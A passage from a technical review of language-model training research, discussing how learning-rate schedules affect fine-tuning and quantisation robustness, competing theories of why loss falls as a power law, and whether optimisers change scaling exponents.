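| 8 billion, with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The constant-rate model was worse on both measures before fine-tuning and better afterwards in all six comparisons. Some margins are small, such as a 0.3-point lead that is less than the 0.9-point spread among the decayed models of that size, so the consistency of the results is more convincing than any one of them. Among the 8-billion-parameter models with mid-training, the one with the lowest loss before fine-tuning was trained with learning-rate decay only during mid-training. After fine-tuning, it scored 2.5 points below the constant-rate model.

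Yano and colleagues attribute the advantage to a flatter loss landscape. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the trace of the Hessian, a measure of curvature, was two to three times higher after decay. Across the schedules, models with a higher trace tended to score lower after fine-tuning (correlation −0.709). But with only seven models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

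On the river-valley account, a falling learning rate during fine-tuning may instead make up for the missing decay. This could explain why constant-rate models do better than those trained with cosine schedules, which make less progress along the river. It is less convincing for warm-up-stable-decay, where the learning rates add up to nearly as much as with a constant rate, yet the constant-rate model with 8 billion parameters still did 1.4 points better.

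### Longer pre-training and greater sensitivity

More pre-training can also make a model harder to fine-tune, an effect that Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model trained on 3 trillion tokens, to follow instructions. Later checkpoints performed better before fine-tuning, but after it the final one did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the checkpoint from 2.3 trillion tokens, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions.

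Those checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had both trained for longer and reached a lower rate. To separate the two effects, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with its own cosine decay to zero. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, perplexity rose more in models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate also raised perplexity more in those models.

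If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ and the gradient is close to zero beforehand, the pre-training loss rises by about

½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the Hessian. Longer training lowers the starting loss, but this rise can grow faster. Suppose extra training lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.95, while the damage from fine-tuning grows from 0.04 to 0.12. The fine-tuned model then has a loss of 3.07 instead of 3.04.

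Springer and colleagues also analysed a two-layer linear network like the one described earlier, which learns its strongest features first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But random noise in the weights now disturbs that feature too, which adds 2ds²σ, where d is the width of the network and s² is the variance of the noise. The net change is

σ(2ds² − σ)

With d = 100 and s² = 0.001, a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the noisy network's loss by 0.15, while one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.01. The features get weaker as training continues, so the network eventually learns some that raise the loss when its weights are noisy.

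Real fine-tuning gave more mixed results. When the researchers tuned the learning rate for each of six tasks, very long pre-training eventually worsened perplexity on general text for four tasks and on the task itself for only two. A lower fine-tuning rate can limit the damage but may also limit what the model learns. The controlled runs were also extreme, since training 30 million parameters on 128 billion tokens uses more than 200 times as much text per parameter as the Chinchilla rule of thumb.

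Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same growing sensitivity in 60-million-parameter models trained with AdamW on up to 192 billion tokens (*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*). The replication is useful but not independent, because three of the five authors also worked on the earlier paper. Research on quantisation suggests the learning-rate schedule may matter more than the amount of text.

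### Storing weights in fewer bits

Quantisation saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a few values. Four bits allow 16 values and three bits only 8. The rounding acts somewhat like noise. If the allowed values are a distance g apart and the rounding errors are independent, the expected rise in loss is about

g² × tr(H) / 24

where tr(H) is the trace of the Hessian. Going from four bits to three over the same range makes g about 2.1 times larger, so the rise should be about 4.6 times larger. Practical methods choose the rounding to reduce the damage, which makes this only a rough guide.

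*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) measured quantisation error, the relative rise in loss after quantisation, at checkpoints of several public models. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens, this error grew early in training, stayed fairly steady while the learning rate was constant, and rose sharply once the learning rate began to fall.

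Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained a 160-million-parameter model and lowered the learning rate after different amounts of text, from about 10 to 100 billion tokens. The quantisation error after decay was similar each time. Earlier research had concluded that more training data makes quantisation more harmful. The team reproduced that trend with cosine schedules, but with warm-up-stable-decay the error grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in the 160-million-parameter one.

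This weakens the case that training length alone makes models fragile, but it doesn't refute the overtraining results, which concern fine-tuning and random noise and involve much more text per parameter. The learning rate also decayed to zero for all of the controlled models in those experiments, so a difference in its final value can't explain the results. Repeating the experiments with decays of equal length would test whether the schedule explains them.

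Higher peak learning rates reduced the quantisation error. A peak of 0.003 gave about the same loss as 0.001 before quantisation but a lower loss afterwards. Quantisation error also depends on more than the final learning rate. One cosine run with a high peak had a lower loss and a lower quantisation error than a warm-up-stable-decay run with a lower peak.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also tried averaging recent checkpoints from a constant-rate run instead of lowering the rate. At full precision, the averaged model was better than the unaveraged one but worse than those trained with decay. At 3 bits, it had a lower loss than all the models trained with decay.

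The trace of the Hessian rose during decay much as the quantisation error did. Models trained at higher peak learning rates had a lower trace, and rounding raised their loss less even though it moved their weights further. This suggests that the shape of the loss around the weights matters more here than the distance moved.

### Making models flatter on purpose

Flatness could explain why decay harms both fine-tuning and quantisation. But the evidence from Yano and colleagues, and from Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, is correlational, because both groups changed the training recipe and then measured the curvature. Springer and colleagues changed the length of training and measured sensitivity. Step size and forgetting can explain the data-order results without flatness.

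Watts and colleagues tried to change flatness directly with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, but roughly doubles the computation per step.

Watts and colleagues fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on computer code until they reached the same loss on it. The pre-training loss rose by about 0.5 in the ordinary model and 0.1 in the SAM model. SAM also did better when the models had the same pre-training loss, so it doesn't help merely by slowing training down. In a larger test, they took a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and used SAM only for the next 50 billion. Its benchmark scores then fell 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics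 and 40% less after 4-bit quantisation.

Higher peak learning rates and shorter decays also reduced forgetting. Decaying over the last 5% of training gave the best results after fine-tuning, while decaying over the last 20% gave the lowest pre-training loss. Changing the peak rate or decay length affects noise and training progress as well as flatness, so the SAM experiments are better evidence for the effect of flatness. Their results agree with the equal-loss experiments of 2022, in which flatter models also did better on downstream tasks.

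### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that models computing the same function can differ in flatness, and this problem also affects transformers. Multiplying an attention head's value matrix by 3 and dividing its output matrix by 3 leaves every prediction unchanged, but it makes the second derivatives nine times smaller for the value matrix and nine times larger for the output matrix. If each matrix contributed 1 to the trace before, the total rises from 2 to about 9.1, a larger change than the two- to threefold difference that Yano and colleagues measured.

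Learning-rate decay could have a similar effect by shrinking the weights. When a normalisation layer follows a matrix, halving the matrix leaves the output unchanged but quadruples the curvature. Weight decay tends to bring the weight norm to a level proportional to the square root of the learning rate, so a lower learning rate eventually leads to smaller weights and a higher trace. A short decay may end before the weights have shrunk much, but we can't tell from the trace alone how much of its increase comes from smaller weights.

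Whether the scale matters in practice depends on how one modifies the model. For the earlier loss, ½(uv − 1)², the table shows the average increase that each of two kinds of random error would cause at two equivalent solutions.

| Error in each weight | u = v = 1 | u = 10, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.125 |
| Standard deviation of 5% of the weight | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

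Quantisation methods usually adjust the gap between allowed values to the range of the weights, so their errors scale roughly with the weights. Rescaling the weights alone should therefore make little difference to the quantised model. This makes the rise in quantisation error during decay better evidence of a real change than the rise in the trace. Springer and colleagues added noise of a fixed size based on the initial weights, so their sensitivity measurements could partly reflect how large the weights had become.

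SAM also moves the weights by a fixed distance when it looks for a higher loss, and a fixed distance has less effect on large weights. SAM improves fine-tuning and quantisation, but this doesn't prove that lower curvature is the cause. One could test this by rescaling a trained model so that its trace changes but its predictions don't, then fine-tuning the original and the rescaled copy with learning rates tuned separately for each matrix. If both forget equally, the raw trace is the wrong measure of flatness for predicting forgetting.

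## Explanations of why loss falls as a power law

The learning-rate schedule affects the final loss of a single run, but across many runs the loss still falls roughly as a power law in model size and amount of data. The exponents in the Chinchilla formula were fitted empirically, but several theories now derive such exponents from assumptions. These theories disagree about whether the exponents come from the statistics of text, the width and depth of the network, or the way softmax slows training.

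### Skills learned in order of use

A smooth loss curve could be the sum of many small jumps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and facts. A network has either learned a skill or not, and it learns the most used ones first. The kth most used skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to

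k^(−(1+α))

In the simplest version, each prediction depends on one skill, and learning any skill lowers the loss on its predictions by the same amount. The exponents then follow in three steps:

1. A network with the first n skills still has a high loss wherever it needs a later one. The share of such predictions is the sum of k^(−(1+α)) over all k above n, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α). The excess loss therefore falls as n^(−α).
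2. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model size N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α).
3. If every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, the rarest skill that a network can learn from D examples is the one for which D × n^(−(1+α)) just reaches that number. So n grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

For α = 0.34, the data exponent is 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25. Halving the excess loss takes 7.7 times as many parameters or 15 times as much data. The data requirement grows faster because the additional skills are also rarer.

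This is close to the published Chinchilla exponents of 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. But in the theory, the data exponent is always smaller than the size exponent, and when Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the Chinchilla fit, they got 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data. The agreement is therefore much less impressive than it looked in 2023.

Michaud and colleagues constructed a data set with 500 subtasks to show that the mechanism can work. In each subtask, a network must determine whether three particular bits of a 100-bit string add up to an even or odd number, and the subtasks' frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. The average loss of small networks fell roughly as predicted, with exponents of 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped.

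Language models fit this theory less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss fell at one model size, but on most it fell at several. If the theory is right, most predictions must draw on several skills, whereas the simple derivation assumes that each draws on only one. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any smooth curve could be a sum of unseen jumps.

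They also grouped predictions by the gradients they produce, to find the skills automatically. They tentatively report that the groups' frequencies roughly follow a power law consistent with the exponent they measured for the loss. But the loss exponent was only 0.083, apparently because they fitted the total loss without subtracting the part that no model can remove.

### Features that share dimensions

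A model's internal vectors usually have a few thousand dimensions, but the model has to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens and probably many more concepts. It can do so through superposition, representing them with directions that overlap slightly. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore argue that interference between these directions explains why wider models have lower loss.

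The toy network is trained to compress a list of features into m dimensions and then restore the list. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ of length about 1. If only feature j is present, the output for feature i should be zero, but it receives wᵢ · wⱼ. This adds (wᵢ · wⱼ)² to the loss, apart from corrections that don't affect the exponent.

The squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/m. A vector of length 1 has squared components that add up to 1, and with m equivalent axes, each component contributes 1/m on average. Choosing the directions carefully hardly helps when there are many more features than dimensions. For V vectors, the largest squared overlap is at least

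(V − m) / (m(V − 1))

With 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, this lower limit is 0.00098, almost the same as the average of 0.001 for random vectors. With 2,000 dimensions, it is 0.00048. Doubling the width therefore roughly halves both the interference and the loss.

Liu and colleagues controlled superposition in the toy network by changing the weight decay. With strong weight decay, the network represented only the most common features. The loss then depended on the total frequency of the features it ignored, as in the skills theory, and followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With strong superposition, the loss fell approximately as 1/m for three very different frequency distributions. It fell faster only when the feature frequencies were very uneven, more so than word frequencies.

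They then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the rows of the readout matrix fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. Fitting the loss with a power law in width plus a constant gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. The Chinchilla models give a similar value. Their lossPower-law exponent for parameter count is 0.35, and their parameter count grew as m^2.52, so the exponent for width is 2.52 × 0.35 = 0.88.

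A matching exponent does not identify the mechanism. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier theory in which loss is also inversely proportional to width, because many parts of a network do the same job and their independent errors partly cancel. The overlaps in the readout are weak evidence too, since random vectors would show the same trend. Wider models are also usually deeper, so a fit to width alone includes the benefit of extra layers.

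The damage from overlap also depends on how the network reads its features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives an example with two features stored in a single dimension. If both features are rarely present, a simple non-linear function can recover them almost perfectly, whereas any linear function loses at least half of the variance of each. The 1/m law thus depends on how features are read as well as on geometry.

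A limit on width can explain scaling without this kind of interference argument. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a model that predicts each word from the previous one using random embeddings of limited width. The readout is always the best possible one, so incomplete training can't affect the result. When word frequencies fall faster than 1/rank, the model's error falls as a power law in width, with an exponent that depends on those frequencies. When they fall more slowly and the vocabulary is very large, a width far below the vocabulary size hardly reduces the error. Enoch and Dohmatob measured rank exponents of about 0.94 in two collections of real text, which means that frequencies fell slightly more slowly than 1/rank. They also note that too little data, too small a representation or incomplete training can produce similar learning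 curves.

One could test the superposition theory more directly by training language models with the same width and depth but different amounts of overlap between features, then checking whether their losses differ as the theory predicts. A fit across existing models can't separate the effect of overlap from the effects of everything else that changes with size.

### Averaging over layers

More layers should reduce the loss as well. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) summarises two possible laws for a network with ℓ layers. The loss due to limited depth falls as 1/ℓ³ if the layers work like small steps along a smooth path, and as 1/ℓ if they make similar corrections with independent errors.

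The second law follows from averaging. Suppose ℓ layers together have to add a vector u to the current vector, and each adds u/ℓ plus an independent error of size e/ℓ. The squared errors add up to ℓ × e²/ℓ², or e²/ℓ. Small errors raise the loss in proportion to their square, so this part of the loss halves when the number of layers doubles.

Liu and Gore report that evidence from language models favours averaging, because layers tend to change the internal vector in small, similar steps. This agrees with the finding that most layers in pre-norm networks are individually dispensable. It also suggests that the power law may reflect how current networks use their layers rather than a limit on what depth can achieve.

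The width and depth laws together give an exponent for model size. A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has roughly 12m²ℓ parameters, so if width and depth grow in proportion, the parameter count N grows as m³. Both 1/m and 1/ℓ then fall as N^(−1/3), and this exponent of 1/3 is close to the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 or 0.35.

If the loss from limited width m is c/m and the loss from limited depth ℓ is d/ℓ, the best ratio of width to depth for a fixed number of parameters is m/ℓ = c/(2d). On the Chinchilla data, Liu and Gore estimate this ratio at about 64, but ratios from about 20 to 180 raise the reducible loss less than 5% above its minimum. DepthBench's 400-million-parameter models fell within this range with both 16 and 32 layers, if one ignores their embeddings. This could be why doubling the depth of its pre-norm models changed the loss so little.

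These fits test the theory only weakly. Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at their theoretical values and adjusted only the coefficients, so the fits show that the theory is compatible with the data but not that other exponents would fit worse. For Pythia, they fitted three constants to six models, and width and depth mostly grow together in that family. They acknowledge that their evidence for the width and depth laws is less conclusive than their evidence for how loss falls with training time.

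### Slow progress on confident predictions

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that loss falls as a power law in training time because of softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. To predict a token with near certainty, the model has to give it a much higher score than any other. In their account, the model learns more and more slowly as this difference grows, which produces a power law even if the data don't contain one.

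They study a single layer that learns to imitate a fixed layer with the same structure, called the teacher. Let b be the typical spread of the learner's scores. The teacher's spread is much larger, so its predictions are nearly certain. Training time t is the sum of the learning rates so far. The argument has four steps:

1. The learner's weights soon point in roughly the right direction. After that, training mainly has to make them larger, which increases b.
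2. For most inputs, one token is clearly ahead, so the learner is already confident and correct. The remaining loss comes from inputs where the top two tokens are nearly tied. The learner is unsure if the gap between them is less than about 1/b, relative to the spread of the scores. If the gaps vary continuously down to zero, the share of such inputs is proportional to 1/b, and so is the loss.
3. The slope of 1/b is −1/b², so gradient descent increases b at a rate proportional to 1/b². It follows that b³ is proportional to t.
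4. The loss is proportional to 1/b and therefore to t^(−1/3).

Halving the loss requires doubling b, which takes eight times as much training in total. The frequencies of words or skills don't appear in the argument, so they can change the coefficient but not the exponent.

However, the exponent of 1/3 is universal only among problems that contain both ambiguous inputs (near ties) and nearly certain answers. In the case that Kunstner and colleagues solved, every class had a single input and there were no near ties, so the loss on each class fell as 1/t under gradient descent.

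In experiments, the loss of a learner with 128 possible outputs followed the predicted power law when the teacher's predictions were sharply peaked, but fell almost exponentially when they were nearly flat. Liu and colleagues found the same exponent of 1/3 when they gave the inputs a power-law structure, added layers, or trained a small network on handwritten digits.

The law also appeared in some runs where weight decay had stopped b from growing. The weights were still changing direction, which step 1 ignores. The derivation therefore doesn't fully explain the law, which seems to hold more generally.

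Liu and colleagues fitted language models' loss during training with a power law in t plus a constant. The exponents were close to 1/3 for Pythia models of several sizes, and OLMo models behaved similarly. After subtracting each model's constant, the Pythia curves nearly coincided, so model size seems to affect the final loss more than how quickly the model approaches it. But the constant is not known in advance, and the fitted exponent depends strongly on its value.

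It is also doubtful how well the readout satisfies the theory's conditions. The power law should hold when b is well above a threshold that depends on vocabulary size, but well below the teacher's spread. Assuming normally distributed scores, Liu and colleagues estimate that the threshold is about 4.6 and that the teacher needs a spread of at least 6.9 to match the uncertainty of text. If the true spread is near 6.9, there is little room between the two. In their simulations, the power law became clear only at much larger spreads, such as 100. Real scores are not normally distributed, and text mixes very predictable tokens with unpredictable ones, so the theory may still apply to many tokens.

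### The same effect inside attention

In Pythia, the spread of the output scores at first grew roughly as t^(1/3), then stopped while the loss continued to fall. A follow-up paper, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, September 2026), proposes that attention, which also uses softmax, is responsible for the later fall in loss. The paper studies a toy network with two softmax functions. One chooses among eight ways of processing the input, much as attention chooses among earlier tokens, and the other predicts the output.

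The loss fell as t^(−1/3) whenever at least one of the two had to produce sharply peaked weights, and it could fall much faster when neither did. The paper explains this with the near-tie argument in step 2. As long as near ties occur, any smooth measure of error that is zero only for the correct weights gives a loss proportional to 1/b. The argument therefore applies whether the softmax is at the end of the network or in the middle.

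In the largest Pythia model, the attention weights in later layers were often sharply peaked, and near ties occurred. Late in training, the scores in some attention heads were still growing roughly as t^(1/3), while the output scores were not.

The output softmax can't be the only cause of slow training. Liu and colleagues also trained a 160-million-parameter model to reproduce an existing model's output scores using squared error, which bypasses the output softmax. The loss still fell approximately as t^(−1/3) towards the end, rather than converging quickly, and the scores in some attention heads kept growing.

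The evidence for attention is less complete, because the experiment didn't remove the softmax from attention. Attention sinks also complicate the measurements, because they make a head's attention sharply peaked without any difficult choice among earlier tokens. Sun and colleagues found that sinks became more common with longer training, so some of the growing scores may come from heads with sinks. Repeating the measurements in models with gated attention, which have almost no sinks, would help settle this.

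### Exponents calculated from text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view and calculate the data exponent from the training text. They assume that more data helps mainly by letting a model use tokens from further back in the context.

The theory needs two measurements. One is how much uncertainty about the next token remains when a predictor knows the previous n tokens. This conditional entropy, Hₙ, approaches its final level as n^(−γ). The other is the strength of the correlation between tokens that are n positions apart, which falls as n^(−β). The derivation then goes as follows:

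1. A correlation estimated from P tokens has a random error proportional to 1/√P.
2. A model can therefore detect correlations only up to the distance n where n^(−β) equals 1/√P. This distance grows as P^(1/(2β)).
3. If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its loss is about Hₙ, so the excess loss falls as n^(−γ).
4. Combining the two gives an excess loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

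The data exponent is therefore γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues calculated it for TinyStories (short stories written by language models) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles).

| Text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much text would extend the usable distance by a factor of 3.7 and reduce the excess loss by 35%.

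They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the uncertainties for nearly all the ranges of data they tried. The theory also predicts that the curves of loss against amount of data should coincide for all context lengths if the loss after n tokens is multiplied by n^γ and the amount of data is divided by n^(2β). The curves approximately coincided. This is a stronger test than comparing a single exponent, because it checks the proposed mechanism at many distances.

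The prediction has no constants fitted to the learning curve, but it does depend on trained models. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of their best-trained models, because counting long sequences directly would take far too much text. Different architectures gave consistent values, which supports treating γ as a property of the text. For WikiText, they also had to choose a range for β, because the correlations fall at different rates at short and long distances.

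Step 3 assumes that models quickly learn to use the context within reach. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the losses approached their final levels faster than the overall loss fell, as the theory requires. Cagnetta and colleagues don't expect shallow networks or models based on counting to learn this quickly. They also point out that they had only enough data for models to use the last few tens of tokens, so the theory remains untested for the long contexts and trillions of training tokens of current models.

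### Where the two accounts conflict

If softmax sets the exponent, it should be 1/3 for nearly any text, whereas if the exponent is γ/(2β), it should change with the text. The two values of γ/(2β) calculated so far are only about half of 1/3. They differ from each other by about 1.6 times their combined error, so the difference between them is uncertain.

The theories describe slightly different situations. Cagnetta and colleagues study how low the loss can go with a limited amount of text when model size and computation are not the constraint. The softmax theory describes how fast the loss falls during training when new text is always available. In ordinary pre-training, the model sees most text about once, so the number of tokens and the number of steps grow together, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

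Liu and Gore suggest that the theories apply to different stages of training. Early on, predictions are fairly flat, so the exponent depends on the data. Later, predictions become sharply peaked and the exponent becomes 1/3. As evidence, they say that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 match early training, while later training follows a steeper curve.

This can't be the whole answer if both laws continue indefinitely. Training once on P tokens can't beat the best way of training on those tokens. If the best achievable excess loss falls only as P^(−0.14), a curve that falls as P^(−1/3) must eventually reach that limit. The data-dependent exponent would then set the rate late in training rather than early. Liu and Gore's order could hold only if the statistics of text changed at longer distances or the slower law stopped applying for some other reason.

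Part of the conflict may come from how researchers fit the curves. In their attention paper, Liu and colleagues object that the language-statistics analysis leaves out irreducible loss, the term E in the Chinchilla formula. Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.7 and the rest of the loss falls from 2 to 1 when the data increase eightfold, an exponent of 1/3. The total loss then falls from 3.7 to 2.7, and a power law fitted to it has an exponent of only 0.15. Subtracting the irreducible loss could therefore raise the measured exponents a lot. But it would also raise the estimate of γ, and with it the prediction, so the objection doesn't show that the theory is wrong.

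Artificial languages would allow a cleaner test, because a grammar can generate text whose irreducible loss is known and, as Cagnetta and colleagues note, whose γ and β can be varied independently. One could train the same transformer on several of these languages, varying the number of unique training tokens separately from the number of training steps. With unlimited new text, the softmax theory predicts an exponent of 1/3 in training time for every language with sufficiently peaked predictions. With limited text and enough training, the other theory predicts an exponent of γ/(2β) in the number of unique tokens. Both could be right, in which case the experiment would show which limit matters at a given scale.

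Liu and Gore conclude from the softmax theory that pre-training is limited by the number of steps, so reusing text could be nearly as good as finding more once a data set is large and varied enough. If the usable distance instead depends on the number of different tokens, repetition should stop helping much sooner.

### Is a mechanics of learning emerging?

Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws with Kepler's laws. They argue that a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is taking shape. Like mechanics in physics, it would describe how a system changes over time, and it would aim to predict measurable quantities such as the loss without following every weight.

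A common criticism is that such theories mostly recover what experiments had already shown. According to Liu and colleagues' softmax paper, for example, one of the first studies of scaling in language models reported exponents of 0.30 and 0.36 in 2017, years before anyone derived an exponent of 1/3. It is easier to find assumptions that lead to a result when the result is already known. The theories of skills, superposition and softmax start from very different assumptions, yet each partly agrees with the same Chinchilla results.

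The usual reply is that a theory has to explain known facts before anyone can trust it to predict new ones. Some of the theories here have begun to make new predictions. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory predicted that the loss curves for different context lengths would coincide after rescaling. The softmax theory predicted that scores would grow as t^(1/3), which led researchers to look inside attention heads. Researchers have also used formulas for the effect of the learning rate to derive schedules that beat standard ones.

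I find this reply convincing for individual mechanisms, but less so for scaling laws as a whole.

The exponents describe how fast the loss falls, but a developer also needs the coefficients, which set the best ratio of width to depth and the best number of tokens per parameter. Liu and Gore expect the exponents to be fixed, so they argue that researchers should now concentrate on the coefficients. At present, researchers can obtain the coefficients only from fits, and none of the theories can calculate them from a network's design and its training text.

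## Whether architecture and optimiser change the scaling exponent

If a better optimiser or architecture changes only the coefficient of a scaling law, it saves the same fraction of data or compute at every scale. If it improves the exponent, the saving grows with scale, so an improvement that looks minor in a small experiment could matter a lot in a large training run.

### A small difference that compounds

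Suppose an optimiser lowers loss as much as training on 1.4 times the data. With the published Chinchilla exponent of 0.28, it multiplies the data term by 1.4^(−0.28), or 0.91, a 9% reduction whether the model trains on a billion tokens or a trillion. If the optimiser also raises the exponent from 0.28 to 0.30, the data term falls by a further factor of 1,000^0.02, or about 1.15, between a billion and a trillion tokens. At a trillion tokens, the optimiser would then be equivalent to 2.3 times the data.

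Such a difference is hard to detect over the range most researchers can afford. Between one and ten billion tokens, the higher exponent lowers the data term by only an extra 4.5%. This is about 0.03 in loss, just two to three times the typical difference between random seeds in the experiments on the effective learning rate.

The result also depends on the formula used to fit the scaling law. In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to two architectures at five compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications in a training run). A formula that adds separate terms for model size and data, as Chinchilla's does, had average errors of 0.48% and 0.62% on the best runs. Letting the two terms interact reduced the errors to 0.13% and 0.11%. The additive formula was least accurate at the smallest and largest budgets,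 which have the most influence on a fitted exponent.

### The argument for fixed exponents

Liu and Gore argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents, and that architecture, data and optimiser change only the coefficients. For N parameters and D tokens, the excess loss in their theory is

c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3)

Training compute C is about 6ND. For a given C, the loss is lowest when the two terms are equal, so N and D both grow as √C and the excess loss falls as C^(−1/6). Halving the excess loss takes 64 times the compute. A better design would lower c_N or c_D, but the factor of 64 would stay the same.

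They expect this to hold for mixture-of-experts models, attention residuals and looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. They also describe Muon's advantage as a constant factor. But they call the theory a hypothesis that needs more verification. When they let the exponent for training time vary in four Pythia models, they got values from 0.31 to 0.37, a range about three times the difference of 0.02 in the example above.

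### One law for several optimisers

In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters using AdamW, Muon and three other optimisers. They first fitted a separate Chinchilla formula to each optimiser. The data exponent was 0.38 for AdamW and 0.27 for Muon, which would make Muon the worse choice at large scale. However, the fitted irreducible loss was also different, at 2.11 for AdamW and 1.90 for Muon. This term is meant to measure the unpredictability of text, which can't depend on the optimiser. Leaving out a single run could also change an exponent and its coefficient a lot while barely changing the fitted curve.

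They therefore proposed a law with shared constants:

L = E + A/(ρ_N N)^α + B/(ρ_D D)^β

In the scaling law that Volkova and colleagues fitted, only two numbers differ between optimisers. ρ_N is the model's effective size relative to training with AdamW, and ρ_D is the effective amount of data on the same basis. ρ_N stayed between 0.95 and 1.02, so the optimisers differed almost entirely in how well they used data. For Muon, ρ_D was 2.08 in one model family and 1.41 in another. When the law was fitted to models below one billion parameters, its error on the 1.5-billion-parameter models was less than half that of separate fits for each optimiser.

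This is good evidence that the shared law is more reliable for forecasting, but not that the exponents are equal. Volkova and colleagues fixed the other optimisers' exponents at the values from the AdamW runs. The reported fitting error for Muon was at least six times larger with the shared law than with a separate fit. A law with fewer adjustable constants always fits less closely, but a real difference in exponents would also increase the error.

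Their theoretical analysis includes an optimiser that changes the exponent. For a simple quadratic loss, the error after k steps of gradient descent falls as k^(−ω), where ω depends on the curvatures. With accelerated gradient descent, a form of momentum, it falls as k^(−(ω+1)). To reconcile this with their law, they assume a conversion between theoretical and measured loss that turns the difference into a change in ρ_D.

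### Different progress per step, the same data exponent

Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*, suggest why optimisers might share an exponent. They used a single-layer toy model like the one in the softmax theory and divided its loss into two parts. One part remains because the weights are still too small to give confident predictions, and the other because gradient noise keeps the weights from pointing in exactly the right direction.

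With SGD, both parts fell roughly as t^(−1/3), where t is the number of steps. With Adam, the first fell faster, with an exponent of 0.48, and the second hardly fell at all, with an exponent of 0.08. A higher learning rate η reduces the first part but increases the second. For a fixed batch size, the theory gives approximately

- confidence part: (ηD)^(−1/(3−q))
- direction part: η^(2/(3−q)) D^(−(1−q)/(3−q))

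Here q depends on how the optimiser's steps change as the weights grow, and it is zero for SGD. The best learning rate keeps the two parts in a fixed ratio, so η must fall as D^(−q/3). Substituting this into either expression gives D^(−1/3) for any q.

Lee and colleagues tested seven optimisers, including Muon. When they tuned the learning rate for each amount of data, six had scaling exponents within 2.5% of 1/3. The seventh, sign descent, reached 1/3 only when they also tuned the batch size.

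This result depends on tuning the learning rate. Adam's best learning rate fell roughly as D^(−0.25). If a researcher kept the rate constant, the direction part would eventually dominate and the measured exponent would approach 0.08. Adam would then appear to scale far worse than SGD, even though the two have the same exponent when tuned. The result may not apply to transformers, because the toy model has only one layer and uses no weight decay.

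### Random features

In another solvable model, the optimiser does seem to change the exponent. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, used networks with a fixed random hidden layer and trainable output weights. The variance of the inputs along the ith direction was i^(−(1+s)), so a few directions dominate when s is high. Ramani and Jain consider s ≈ 1 typical of language.

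Gradient descent was compared with simplified versions of other optimisers. The natural gradient fully corrects for differences in curvature, so the model learns strong and weak directions equally fast. The table gives the scaling exponent for the number of random features.

| Optimiser | s = 0.25 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Simplified AdamW | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Simplified Muon | 0.35 | 0.31 |
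| Natural gradient | 0.35 | 0.31 |

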